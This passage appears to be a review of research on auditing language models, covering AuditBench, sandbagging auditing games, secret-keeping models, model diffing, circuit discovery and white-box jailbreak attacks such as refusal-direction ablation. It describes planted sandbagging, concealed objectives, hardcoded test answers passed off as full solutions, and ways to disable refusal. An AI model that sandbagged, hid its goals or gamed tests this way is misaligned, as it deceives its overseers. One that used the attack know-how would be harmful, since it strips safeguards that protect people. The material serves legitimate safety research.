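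The gains from black-box tools were also uneven. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% of runs against document-trained models with lighter concealment training and 82.6% against those trained with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. Black-box tools did better overall, but on the hardest group, which combined transcripts with KTO, no tool of either kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

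AuditBench's design may understate what white-box access can do. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracles all read activations from the same 50 generic prompts, and a behaviour that needs a special context may not show up in those activations. In the auditing game described earlier, the NLA agents first got the model to misbehave and then read its activations on that reply. AuditBench also did not include NLAs, which came out later.

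### Why good evidence did not always help

The regulation sceptic is also the strongest example in favour of SAEs. With an SAE, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts on this model, up from 1 of 16. The tool listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government systems, so the agent asked the model about AI policy until a bias against regulating AI became clear. The example is weakened because the researchers had tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including this one, and because two of the scaffolded black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on it.

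In another case, the agent missed equally direct evidence. When given an impossible programming problem, one model hardcodes the expected test answers and presents the code as a full solution. The SAE listed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and never gave the model an impossible programming problem.

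Sheshadri and colleagues first scored each tool without an agent, by having a language model judge whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to raise the agent's success rate, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that agents underuse their tools. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never called it. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied words that the model would probably have said anyway. Scaffolded text completion reliably brought out some behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the plain version succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

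A tool can also draw the agent away from a method that works. In 41 of 64 runs, agents with Petri's transcripts identified a model that defers to mistaken users, compared with 17 runs for agents with chat alone. But they identified a model with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone, which nearly cancelled the gain. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. Honesty steering did more damage because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

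Finally, an agent may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. Petri's summaries of one model described enthusiasm that grew as the conversation went on, which was the planted behaviour, but the agents reported sycophancy.

A more capable agent might close part of this gap, as the researchers suggest. It would probably choose better prompts and call its tools more often. It is less clear whether such an agent would handle misleading evidence better, and the benchmark cannot show this because it used only one auditor model.

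### A test that includes innocent models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent may make nine wrong guesses for each right one. The benchmark therefore measures how often a tool helps find a flaw, but not how often it leads an auditor to wrongly flag a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested both. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify which ones did.

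The red team designed the game to be hard. One sandbagger, Cedar, had learned to imitate a much smaller model unless its input contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. Two of the three models that were not sandbagging had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

After 160 hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three innocent models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. One of the innocent models, Yew, was a copy of the small model the team used as its trusted reference, padded with layers that do nothing. The team expected a model of Yew's size to perform better, and put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%. The team may have exaggerated its probabilities, because to win it had to assign at least 90%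 to each real sandbagger.

The team had better evidence than it used. It had trained probes on activations from models told to make true or false statements while playing an honest or dishonest character. Across many tests, these probes gave Cedar high deception scores more consistently than any other model. But they also reacted to double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to overrule its reading of the transcripts. This is another case where good evidence did not help the auditors, who this time were human. Their distrust was reasonable, since they could not separate the false signals from the real ones during the game.

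Training the models was the most effective method. In a second phase of 80 hours, the team fine-tuned models on a single correct solution to a test question and measured how much their scores on the rest of the test improved. Cedar's score rose sharply, and the team identified it. The final result was still only two of five, partly because the team ran out of time to try the method on Yew or on Oak's hacking exercises. Tests after the game showed that the method would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 points. One model that was not sandbagging also gained 10 points on a science test, so an improvement does not prove sandbagging.

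This method counts as white-box access because it changes the model's weights, but it doesn't require interpreting the model's internals. Taylor and colleagues recommend it for removing sandbagging, since an auditor who only needs a model's true score doesn't have to know why the first score was low. They caution that a password lock may be easier to remove than underperformance that serves the model's own goals.

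The researchers used SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers. Both sandbagging models had active features for programming errors and hedging. But on the same tests, the original Llama model's top feature was about refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. A blue team could easily have taken that as a sign of sandbagging too.

### Models that keep a secret

Auditing is easier if the auditor knows what kind of thing to look for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gives hints about a secret word, one follows an instruction encoded in the prompt, and one gives answers that fit the user's gender. The researchers told a small auditor model which kind of secret to look for, showed it a conversation and one tool's output, and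 asked it to guess the secret.

For the encoded instruction and the user's gender, prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and SAEs usually beat the conversation alone, but by a smaller margin. When the researchers ran the same tools on the original model, which had no secret, the tools gave no benefit except on the encoded instruction, which that model could already partly decode. The benefit therefore came mostly from the secret and not from extra text in the auditor's prompt.

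The white-box tools worked better when the model was answering an ordinary question than when it was refusing to reveal the secret. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without using the secret, so its activations at that point may not contain it. This is another argument against applying white-box tools only to generic prompts, as AuditBench did.

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study of secret-word models, reported the opposite ranking, with the logit lens and SAEs well ahead of prompting. A footnote in the later paper suggests that such rankings are fragile. For a previous draft, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in ordinary chat data. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made white-box tools "unrealistically effective" on the secret word.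 The final training data has ten unrelated examples for every one that teaches the secret.

### Comparing a model with its original

Those biased patterns are easiest to see when the auditor also has the model from before fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they averaged the difference over all the texts:

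δ_j = mean(h_j, fine-tuned − h_j, original)

If fine-tuning changes the average activation at one position from (2.0, 1.0) to (2.5, 1.0), the difference δ is (0.5, 0). δ often contains readable information about the training, even when it is measured on random web pages unrelated to the training topic (false facts about cakes, for example). When the researchers converted δ into tokens, 20 to 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the model. When they added δ to the model's activations, its replies to unrelated requests began to resemble the training data.

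They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to each pair of models, and tested it on 33 model organisms. The agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for the best black-box agent, which had 50 prompts. This is one of the largest white-box gains reported, but identifying the subject is a modest goal. The agent got most of the details right for only 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the black-box agent.

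Minder and colleagues suspect that δ is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its training error by thinking about baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h′ = P·h_original + (I − P)·h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

With δ = (0.5, 0), this resets the first number to its original value and leaves the second unchanged. An original activation of (2.1, 0.9) and a fine-tuned one of (2.7, 0.4) would give (2.1, 0.4). The change made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if δ helped only on the training set.

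Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind, which limits the method's usefulness for auditing commercial models. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the trace, and the agent's advantage disappeared when there was as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data.

Comparison methods have also reached AuditBench. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes one that uses weights instead of activations. It takes the difference between the fine-tuned and original weight matrices and splits it into a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

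ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

It then keeps only the first and largest part, assuming that the planted behaviour is concentrated there. This method substantially outperformed earlier ones on document-trained models, but on transcript-trained models it stayed near the baseline, much like the other tools. A second method, which amplifies the differences between the two models' token scores, did equally well. The paper calls this second method black-box, though it needs token probabilities. It also works without the original model, by using a copy with a safety prompt as the reference. This is useful because an outside auditor may not have a suitable original.

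### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers trained flaws into all these targets. The main test of whether the tools work elsewhere is an August 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, which looked at oddities that nobody deliberately trained in. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs gave no uplift. The study uses an automated pipeline called CHIVE, which samples 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users. An investigating model looks for something unexpected in the replies, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what causes the behaviour. A separate judge reviews the evidence.

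Each test question comes from the experiments and is a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are plausible, because the investigating model had thought each of them worth testing. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and the claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. When given a tool, it can also call it up to five times to examine the target's activations.

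The predictor may read from the model but may not intervene on it. It cannot edit the prompt and run the model again, because that is the experiment whose result it has to predict. It also cannot steer the model or replace some of its activations, because that would come close to running the experiment. The rule keeps the test fair, but it excludes the methods best suited to the question, which is causal. An auditor with full access could intervene, so the null result applies to the three reading tools and not to white-box access in general.

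Within those limits, the result is fairly solid. The researchers rewrote the tool instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight, and still found no uplift. The tools' output did change the predictor's answers, sometimes for the better, but about as often it was beside the point or misleading. Petri's transcripts had a similar effect in AuditBench, and using a much stronger agent here did not prevent it.

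A common defence of these tools is that they suggest hypotheses, which the auditor can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which NLAs had suggested hypotheses. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. They report that Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases is a small sample, and a cause is easier to guess when someone has already picked out the behaviour to be explained. Still, a tool provides no uplift by suggesting a hypothesis that the auditor would have thought of anyway.

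### Are planted flaws too easy to read?

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the out-of-place content that narrow fine-tuning produces. An auditor can look at the start of the model's reply, find a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, and suspect that someone put it there. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually something in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place.

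Several results fit this explanation. Minder and colleagues found such traces directly. When Cywiński and colleagues diluted the training data, the logit lens and SAEs became much less effective at revealing the secret word. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped with models trained on documents but not with those trained on transcripts.

The AuditBench pattern is weaker support than it seems, though, because the document-trained models were also much easier to audit from outside. They confessed more readily before concealment training, and scaffolded text completion succeeded on more than 80% of runs against them. If their training made them unrealistic, it inflated the scores of both kinds of tool. White-box tools would score lower on more realistic models, but the kind of tool that performs better might not change.

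Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting the same behaviour in different ways. They used small models of about a billion weights and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk with seven training methods, adjusting the training until the models showed the quirk about equally often. AuditBench did not match its models in this way, so some of the differences between its groups may come from how strongly the models showed their behaviour.

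Even after matching, the training method greatly affected how readable the quirks were. The most realistic method rewrites part of the model's original training data, so that the model learns the quirk along with everything else. This usually produced one of the least readable models. Distillation, in which a clean model of a different design learns from the replies of a model that already has the quirk, made quirks even harder to read. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in distilled ones. A possible reason is that a distilled model learns from ordinary-looking replies and never sees the artificial documents or examples that would leave a trace.

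The evidence so far supports the idea that standard organisms are too easy. But when Szablewski and colleagues mixed unrelated data into the training, as Minder and colleagues recommend, this did not reliably hide the quirk. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. The results may differ partly because mixing also weakened the model's belief in the planted facts in Minder and colleagues' experiments, most clearly in a Llama model. The fainter trace they found may therefore partly reflect weaker behaviour.

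Among 19 organisms from this same suite, Wang and colleagues found that those with more general knowledge tended to give better logit-lens results. One would expect the opposite if quirks were visible because clumsy training had damaged the models.

They also trained a new set of medical models with biases about patients' gender, age or race, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. Without added chat data, these models had almost none of the traces that Minder and colleagues describe. An auditing agent with white-box tools still did better than one without them on the racial bias, although steering made it do worse on the age bias. White-box tools can therefore help somewhat with a planted flaw that leaves no obvious trace. Success without the tools depended largely on how often the bias was mentioned in the model's written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79.

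An audit's results depend on how the tool was trained as well as how the target was trained. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that training an activation oracle on a model's own activations made it worse at reading that model when the model hid a secret word. In the condition with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. The word could still be decoded from the activations of these last oracles, but they had learned not to report it. A developer that trains a new oracle for every model it audits could create the same blind spot. Other tools may not share the problem, since the NLA in the auditing game began as a copy of the organism and still found the objective.

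Legible traces therefore explain part of the disagreement, especially the high scores on document-trained models and in comparisons with an original. They do not fully explain why the tools failed in CHIVE, because CHIVE changed the task as well as the origin of the behaviour. Its predictor already had the relevant conversation, was not looking for anything concealed, and could not intervene. To change one thing at a time, researchers could ask CHIVE's questions about a model with a planted quirk, or run the AuditBench agent on distilled versions of the AuditBench models. If the tools failed on the planted quirk too, the kind of question would be the more likely cause. If they worked on the original AuditBench models but not on the distilled ones, the traces would be the more likely cause.

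## Automated discovery of circuits and what it reveals

The reading tools in the CHIVE study almost never revealed how a prompt led to a behaviour. Circuit discovery searches for these connections inside the model. A circuit is the part of a model's computation that produces a particular behaviour. To find it, software alters the model's internal signals one at a time and records which alterations change the output. An auditor could use the resulting map to check why a model refuses dangerous requests, and an attacker could use it to choose which parts to disable.

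### Pruning a graph one connection at a time

Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand. The best-known one completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed a letter to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, to 26 attention heads, which are the components that move information between token positions. (The other main components, MLP blocks, process each position separately.)

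Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the slowest part of this work. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks and whose connections carry activations from one node to a later one. A person still chooses the behaviour, a measure of the output and two sets of prompts. One set brings the behaviour out, as when GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the contrasting set the first year ends in 01, so almost any ending makes sense. The search then goes as follows:

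1. Run the model on the contrasting prompts and store every activation.
2. Start at the output and pick one incoming connection. Run the model on the original prompts, but give this connection its stored value.
3. Measure how much further the output has moved from that of the full model. If the increase is below a threshold τ, remove the connection, which means that it keeps the contrasting value from then on. Otherwise keep it.
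4. When every connection into a node has had its test, move back to the nodes before it and repeat.

In symbols, ACDC removes a connection e from the current graph H if

D(H without e) − D(H) < τ

where D is the distance between the full model's output and that of the pruned graph.

A graph with four connections shows the procedure at work. Nodes A and B feed C, and both C and A feed the output y:

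C = A + 0.2·B

y = C + 0.05·A

On the original prompt, A = 4 and B = 1, so C = 4.2 and y = 4.4. On the contrasting prompt, all four are 0. Let τ be 0.5.

| Connection tested | Output y | Distance from 4.4 | Increase in distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to y | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | Keep |
| A to y | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Remove |
| B to C | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Remove |
| A to C | 0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | Keep |

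The remaining circuit runs from A through C to the output and gives 4.0 instead of 4.4. So A affects the output almost entirely through C. The two removals each lowered the output by only 0.2, but such losses can add up in a graph with thousands of connections. With a threshold of 0.1, ACDC would have kept all four connections.

On the year-comparison task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and they covered all five types of component in the known circuit. Other results were less stable. On two tiny models with known circuits, ACDC did badly when Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with those from contrasting inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when they used zeros.

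The algorithm also tends to miss components that work against the behaviour. In the task with the names, some heads lower the score of the correct name. If the search only checks whether that score stays high, removing these heads looks harmless. A search for components that produce refusals could likewise miss those that suppress them.

### The gradient shortcut and where it errs

ACDC needs a run of the model for every connection it tests, which is a lot even for GPT-2 Small. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of each replacement instead of measuring it:

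estimated change in M = (e_contrasting − e_original) · ∂M/∂e

Here e is the activation on a connection and M is the output measure. One backward pass, which computes gradients, gives ∂M/∂e for every connection.

The formula assumes that M changes at a constant rate from the original value to the contrasting one. Suppose instead that M(e) = 6e − e², so the gradient is 6 − 2e. If e is 1 on the original prompt and 4 on the contrasting one, M rises from 5 to 8, a change of 3. The gradient at e = 1 is 4, so the estimate is 3 × 4 = 12, four times too large. The estimate can also be too small. If e goes from 3 to 0, M falls from 9 to 0, but the gradient at e = 3 is zero, so the estimate is also zero and the search would discard a connection on which the entire output depends.

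In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the gradient estimates matched the measured effects only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as they should have been. The method still agreed with published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, because the estimates only have to put the right connections near the top of the ranking. The published circuits are also an imperfect standard, since they may omit some connections and include others by mistake. Syed and colleagues recommend using the gradient method to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on the rest.

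Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature, meaning change in the gradient itself. Their correction adds a second term, which for a single number is

½ · δ² · M″

where δ is the change in activation and M″ is the rate at which the gradient changes. In the example M″ is −2 and δ is 3 or −3, so the term is −9 in both cases. It turns the estimate of 12 into 3 and the estimate of 0 into −9, both exactly right. A real network isn't a simple quadratic, so some error remains. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split δ into smaller steps, and with five steps they cut the error on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%.

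The relevant curvature is that of the whole network after the altered component. Earlier fixes used the curvature of the component itself, which differed from the network's by a factor of 2 to 66 and was almost uncorrelated with it. Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, which divides the size of the second term by the size of the first estimate. In the first example the score is 9/12 = 0.75, which indicates that the error may be comparable in size to the estimate. Calculating the score requires the same second term as the correction, so using it to decide what to correct saves work only if the correction has several steps.

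*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes ACC++, a method that doesn't use contrasting prompts. To find why an attention head attends to a particular token, ACC++ removes the contributions of earlier components, largest first, until the head's attention to that token drops below a threshold. It records the removed contributions as the cause, then repeats the process for the heads that made them. On the names task in Gemma-2 2B, this left an average of 215 connections, compared with 7,086 for the method's predecessor.

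| Method | Model runs needed |
|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per connection, so up to about 32,000 for GPT-2 Small |
| Gradient estimate | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all connections together |
| Gradient estimate with second term | One forward pass and two backward passes for a component, multiplied by the number of steps |
| ACC++ | One forward pass per prompt |

ACDC tests each connection once, so the number of runs grows no faster than roughly the square of the number of components. Syed and colleagues write that the growth is exponential, which overstates it, but even quadratic growth means far too many runs for a large model.

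### Labelling the parts

Such a search produces a diagram of numbered components, and someone still has to work out what each one does. Barez and colleagues describe the usual automated pipeline as extracting, explaining and verifying. An SAE extracts the features, and language models then propose and score a description of each one, much as Bills and colleagues did for neurons. If a description scores low, the models propose another.

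Suppose the activations predicted from a feature's label are 0, 0, 10 and 10 on four texts, and the real activations are 0, 4, 6 and 10. The correlation is 60/√(100 × 52), or about 0.83, so the label would count as good. The label predicts when the feature is active, but the test does not measure whether the rest of the model uses the feature.

Attention heads and MLP blocks are hard to label because each does many things at once. Circuit Tracer therefore replaces the model's MLP blocks with a substitute network that does approximately the same job through sparse features, and graphs how these features influence one another on a single prompt. The graph is easier to read, but it describes the substitute, which may compute some things differently from the original. Training the substitute can also take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion weights.

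Franco and colleagues applied a similar labelling pipeline to the signals that pass between components in their circuits. A label passed if a judge model matched it to the signal's strongest contexts more often than to random ones, by a standard statistical test. Labels passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient because a vague label can pass it. Gemma-2 2B had the lowest pass rate and is the largest of the three models, though it is still much smaller than commercial models.

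Errors in automated labels are hard to spot because nobody reads most of the labels. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample, perhaps 5%, without knowing which labels have already passed other checks. They also suggest running the pipeline on features whose meaning is known and reporting its error rate with the results.

### Agents that explain whole circuits

Labelling each part separately doesn't explain how the parts work together. In 2026 two research groups built agents that experiment on the components of a known circuit and describe what those components do.

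*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that explains what each component of a circuit does. For each component, the agent proposes three to five hypotheses, chooses experiments to distinguish between them, and repeats until it settles on a description. The researchers tested it on six circuits from published papers and used GPT-5 to compare its descriptions with those of the human experts. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results and asked to answer in one step.

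The researchers then found reasons to doubt the test. When they asked Claude about the circuit for the names without running any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized some of this. To see whether the agent was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed randomly shuffled results into the real ones. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the results were shuffled, so memory can't explain everything, but smaller amounts of noise made little difference.

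The published answers used to grade agents weren't always right. One paper had described an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for contradicting the published answer.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so swaps within the agent's groups should change the output less than swaps between groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' grouping for the names circuit in GPT-2 scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28 and the agent's groupings averaged 0.03. The score checks only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still misdescribe what they do.

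Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, dealt with memorisation by using circuits that are not in the literature. They took 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to run known programs, such as counting or sorting, and wrote down what each of the 163 components does. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervening. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times. It then puts each component in one of five categories, describes it in words and says what task the whole circuit performs. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade counts. On a sample, the resulting grades agreed well with those of human graders.

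| Model behind the agent | Components in the right category | Tasks described correctly | Code that ran without error | Components of a Llama-3-8B circuit described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

The category scores look better than they are because 72 of the 163 components belong to the largest category, so an agent that always chose it would score 44%. Scores for the written descriptions were lower, between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1.

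The three stronger models had more trouble testing hypotheses than forming them. Nearly all their hypotheses followed from what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed, whereas Claude's code usually ran but its tests were more often incomplete.

The last column comes from a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Gemini had been the best at describing tasks on the benchmark, but here it got only one of the ten components right, mostly because it mistook signals that correlate with the answer for causes of it. This is one small circuit, so the ranking could easily change on another. Still, the result suggests that a good score on small artificial models doesn't guarantee skill on a real one.

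Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A correct description is therefore weak evidence that an agent has examined a circuit, and an auditor would need to see the experiments as well as the report.

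Neither group tested whether an agent can find the circuit. An auditor with a suspicious model would have to find the circuit before either system could help.

### Why a circuit that works may be incomplete

Researchers usually check a circuit in two ways. They replace everything outside it with contrasting values and see how much of the behaviour survives (sufficiency), or they replace the circuit itself and see how much of the behaviour disappears (necessity):

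sufficiency = output with only the circuit intact / normal output

necessity = 1 − output with the circuit replaced / normal output

In the four-connection example, the circuit alone outputs 4.0, so its sufficiency is 4.0/4.4, or 91%. With the circuit replaced, the output is 0.2, so its necessity is about 95%. Circuits in real models rarely do this well while staying small. According to Barez and colleagues, these circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

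Redundancy can make the two scores disagree completely. Suppose the output is the larger of two values, y = max(A, B), with A = B = 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. ACDC tests A first and removes it because y is still 4. It then tests B and keeps it because y drops to 0. The resulting circuit, B alone, has a sufficiency of 100%. But if a developer disables B in the real model, A still produces 4, so the necessity is zero. A developer who relied on the sufficiency score and disabled B to remove a harmful behaviour would therefore leave the behaviour intact. Had ACDC tested B first, it would have reported A instead.

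A necessity test would catch this mistake, but only on the prompts in the test set. Franco and colleagues traced the names task separately for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into distinct groups. In GPT-2 the group depended heavily on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M on smaller changes in wording. Across the four languages they compared, the model used many of the same components, but the signals between those components often differed. So a circuit traced from one English template may be only one of several that do the same job. If refusal works like this too, a refusal circuit that passes every test in English could explain little about how the model handles requests in other languages.

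For the same reasons, a report that no circuit was found means little unless it states how much of the model the search covered. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no deception circuit. Suppose the team had thought there was a 10% chance of such a circuit, equally likely to be anywhere, and that the search never misses one in the part it covers. Finding nothing would lower that chance only to 7.2%. Barez and colleagues recommend claiming only that the search found no such circuit in the part it covered, for example the tenth of components and connections that scored highest for influence on the output.

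A useful report would also describe the prompts, because every method here starts from a behaviour that someone already knows how to elicit. If the auditor doesn't know a backdoor's trigger, they have no prompt to trace. Searching every connection would not help, because the backdoor's circuit may have no effect on the output for ordinary prompts. Circuit discovery is therefore better for explaining flaws that an audit has already found than for finding new ones.

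### Circuits for refusal, jailbreaks and insecure code

The work on safety behaviour has mostly looked at why models refuse requests and why they sometimes fail to. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. *JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, examined seven kinds of jailbreak on five models. Successful jailbreaks weakened the components that promote refusal and strengthened those that promote agreement. The model's activations also shifted from those typical of harmful requests towards those typical of harmless ones. The two changes were strongly correlated across models and types of jailbreak.

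This fits earlier studies that He and colleagues summarise, in which researchers linked refusal to one direction in activation space, a sparse set of neurons, a small block of layers or a few attention heads. Weakening these parts made models easier to jailbreak, and strengthening them made models more robust. These findings call for some caution, because researchers looked for a different kind of unit in each study and found a small number of them, and it isn't clear that the studies all describe the same mechanism.

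He and colleagues rank components by how strongly each one's output directly favours refusal words over agreement words. This method is quick, but it misses components that act through later ones, as A did in the four-connection example. A component that recognises a dangerous request early and passes that information to later components could get a low score even if refusal depends on it.

*Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) traces how Gemma-2 2B classifies 472 C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. The model seems to rely mainly on attention heads that respond to signs of safe code, and to call code vulnerable when those heads don't respond. A detector that works this way would tend to pass dangerous code that looks carefully written and flag safe code in an unusual style, which accuracy figures alone would not show.

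The causal effects are large but hard to interpret. Replacing one layer's activations with their average cut the detection of vulnerable code from 100% to 6%, and switching off 20 neurons in another layer halved it. The 100% starting point is suspicious because StarCoder2, a model built for code, had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of only about 3% on the benchmark that supplied the samples. Al Atiiq and colleagues may have measured the drop only on functions that the model they tested had already classified correctly. Disabling an entire layer could also damage much more than vulnerability detection. The usual control is to disable randomly chosen parts of the same size and compare the results.

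### Whether a map exposes a target

Barez and colleagues warn that a published analysis of a refusal circuit could help an attacker write requests that do not activate it. The same analysis could help someone with access to the model's weights find which parts to change. The worry is reasonable, since the studies above found that a few components have a large effect on refusal.

The main reply is that anyone who has the weights already has cruder options. They can delete a filter that sits outside the model, or fine-tune the model itself. Safety training is fragile enough that fine-tuning on an unrelated task sometimes undoes it by accident. One explanation is that safety training often suppresses dangerous abilities without removing them. None of these methods requires knowing where in the model refusal happens, so a map of refusal would help an attacker only if it made attacks cheaper,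 more successful or less damaging to the model's other abilities.

Using a circuit map to disable refusal might damage a model less than a cruder method would, because a precise change could leave more of the model intact. But one of the studies that He and colleagues summarise found that the neurons involved in refusal overlap substantially with those the model needs to be useful, so even a precise change may make the model less useful. Disabling refusal also would not give a model knowledge that it never acquired. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had filtered text about biological threats out of the training data. These models still resisted misuse after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text.

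The reply is weaker for closed models, where an attacker cannot fine-tune the weights, delete the filter or disable a circuit. But the attacker might use a map of an open-weight model to write better prompts for a closed one. The similar patterns across five models make this plausible. Still, Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Pythia differ in how they handle even a simple task involving names, so a map of one model may be a poor guide to another.

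Attackers have one advantage over auditors in using incomplete circuit maps. To show that a model has no dangerous circuit, an auditor must search nearly all of the model, while an attacker needs only one change that works and can test each change by reading the model's replies. Redundancy gives some protection, because a model with several circuits that produce refusals may keep refusing after it loses one. A developer can test for this by disabling the known circuit and checking whether the model still refuses.

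## Attack experiments that use a model's internals

An attacker who works on a model's internals can have up to three advantages. Gradients guide the search for an input or an edit that produces a chosen output. Interpretability reveals what the model represents and where, for example how it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. AI agents can design, test and revise attacks over many rounds with little human help.

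Reported success rates usually reflect the combined effect of these advantages. Measuring how much any one advantage helps requires comparing two attackers who differ only in that advantage, and some of the highest success rates come from experiments without such a comparison.

### Gradient attacks and the refusal direction

The standard gradient attack, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It searches for a short, apparently meaningless string that makes a model answer a request it would normally refuse. The search uses gradients but no knowledge of how the model works internally.

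In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, depends largely on one direction in the activations. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. The attack requires white-box access but no gradients.

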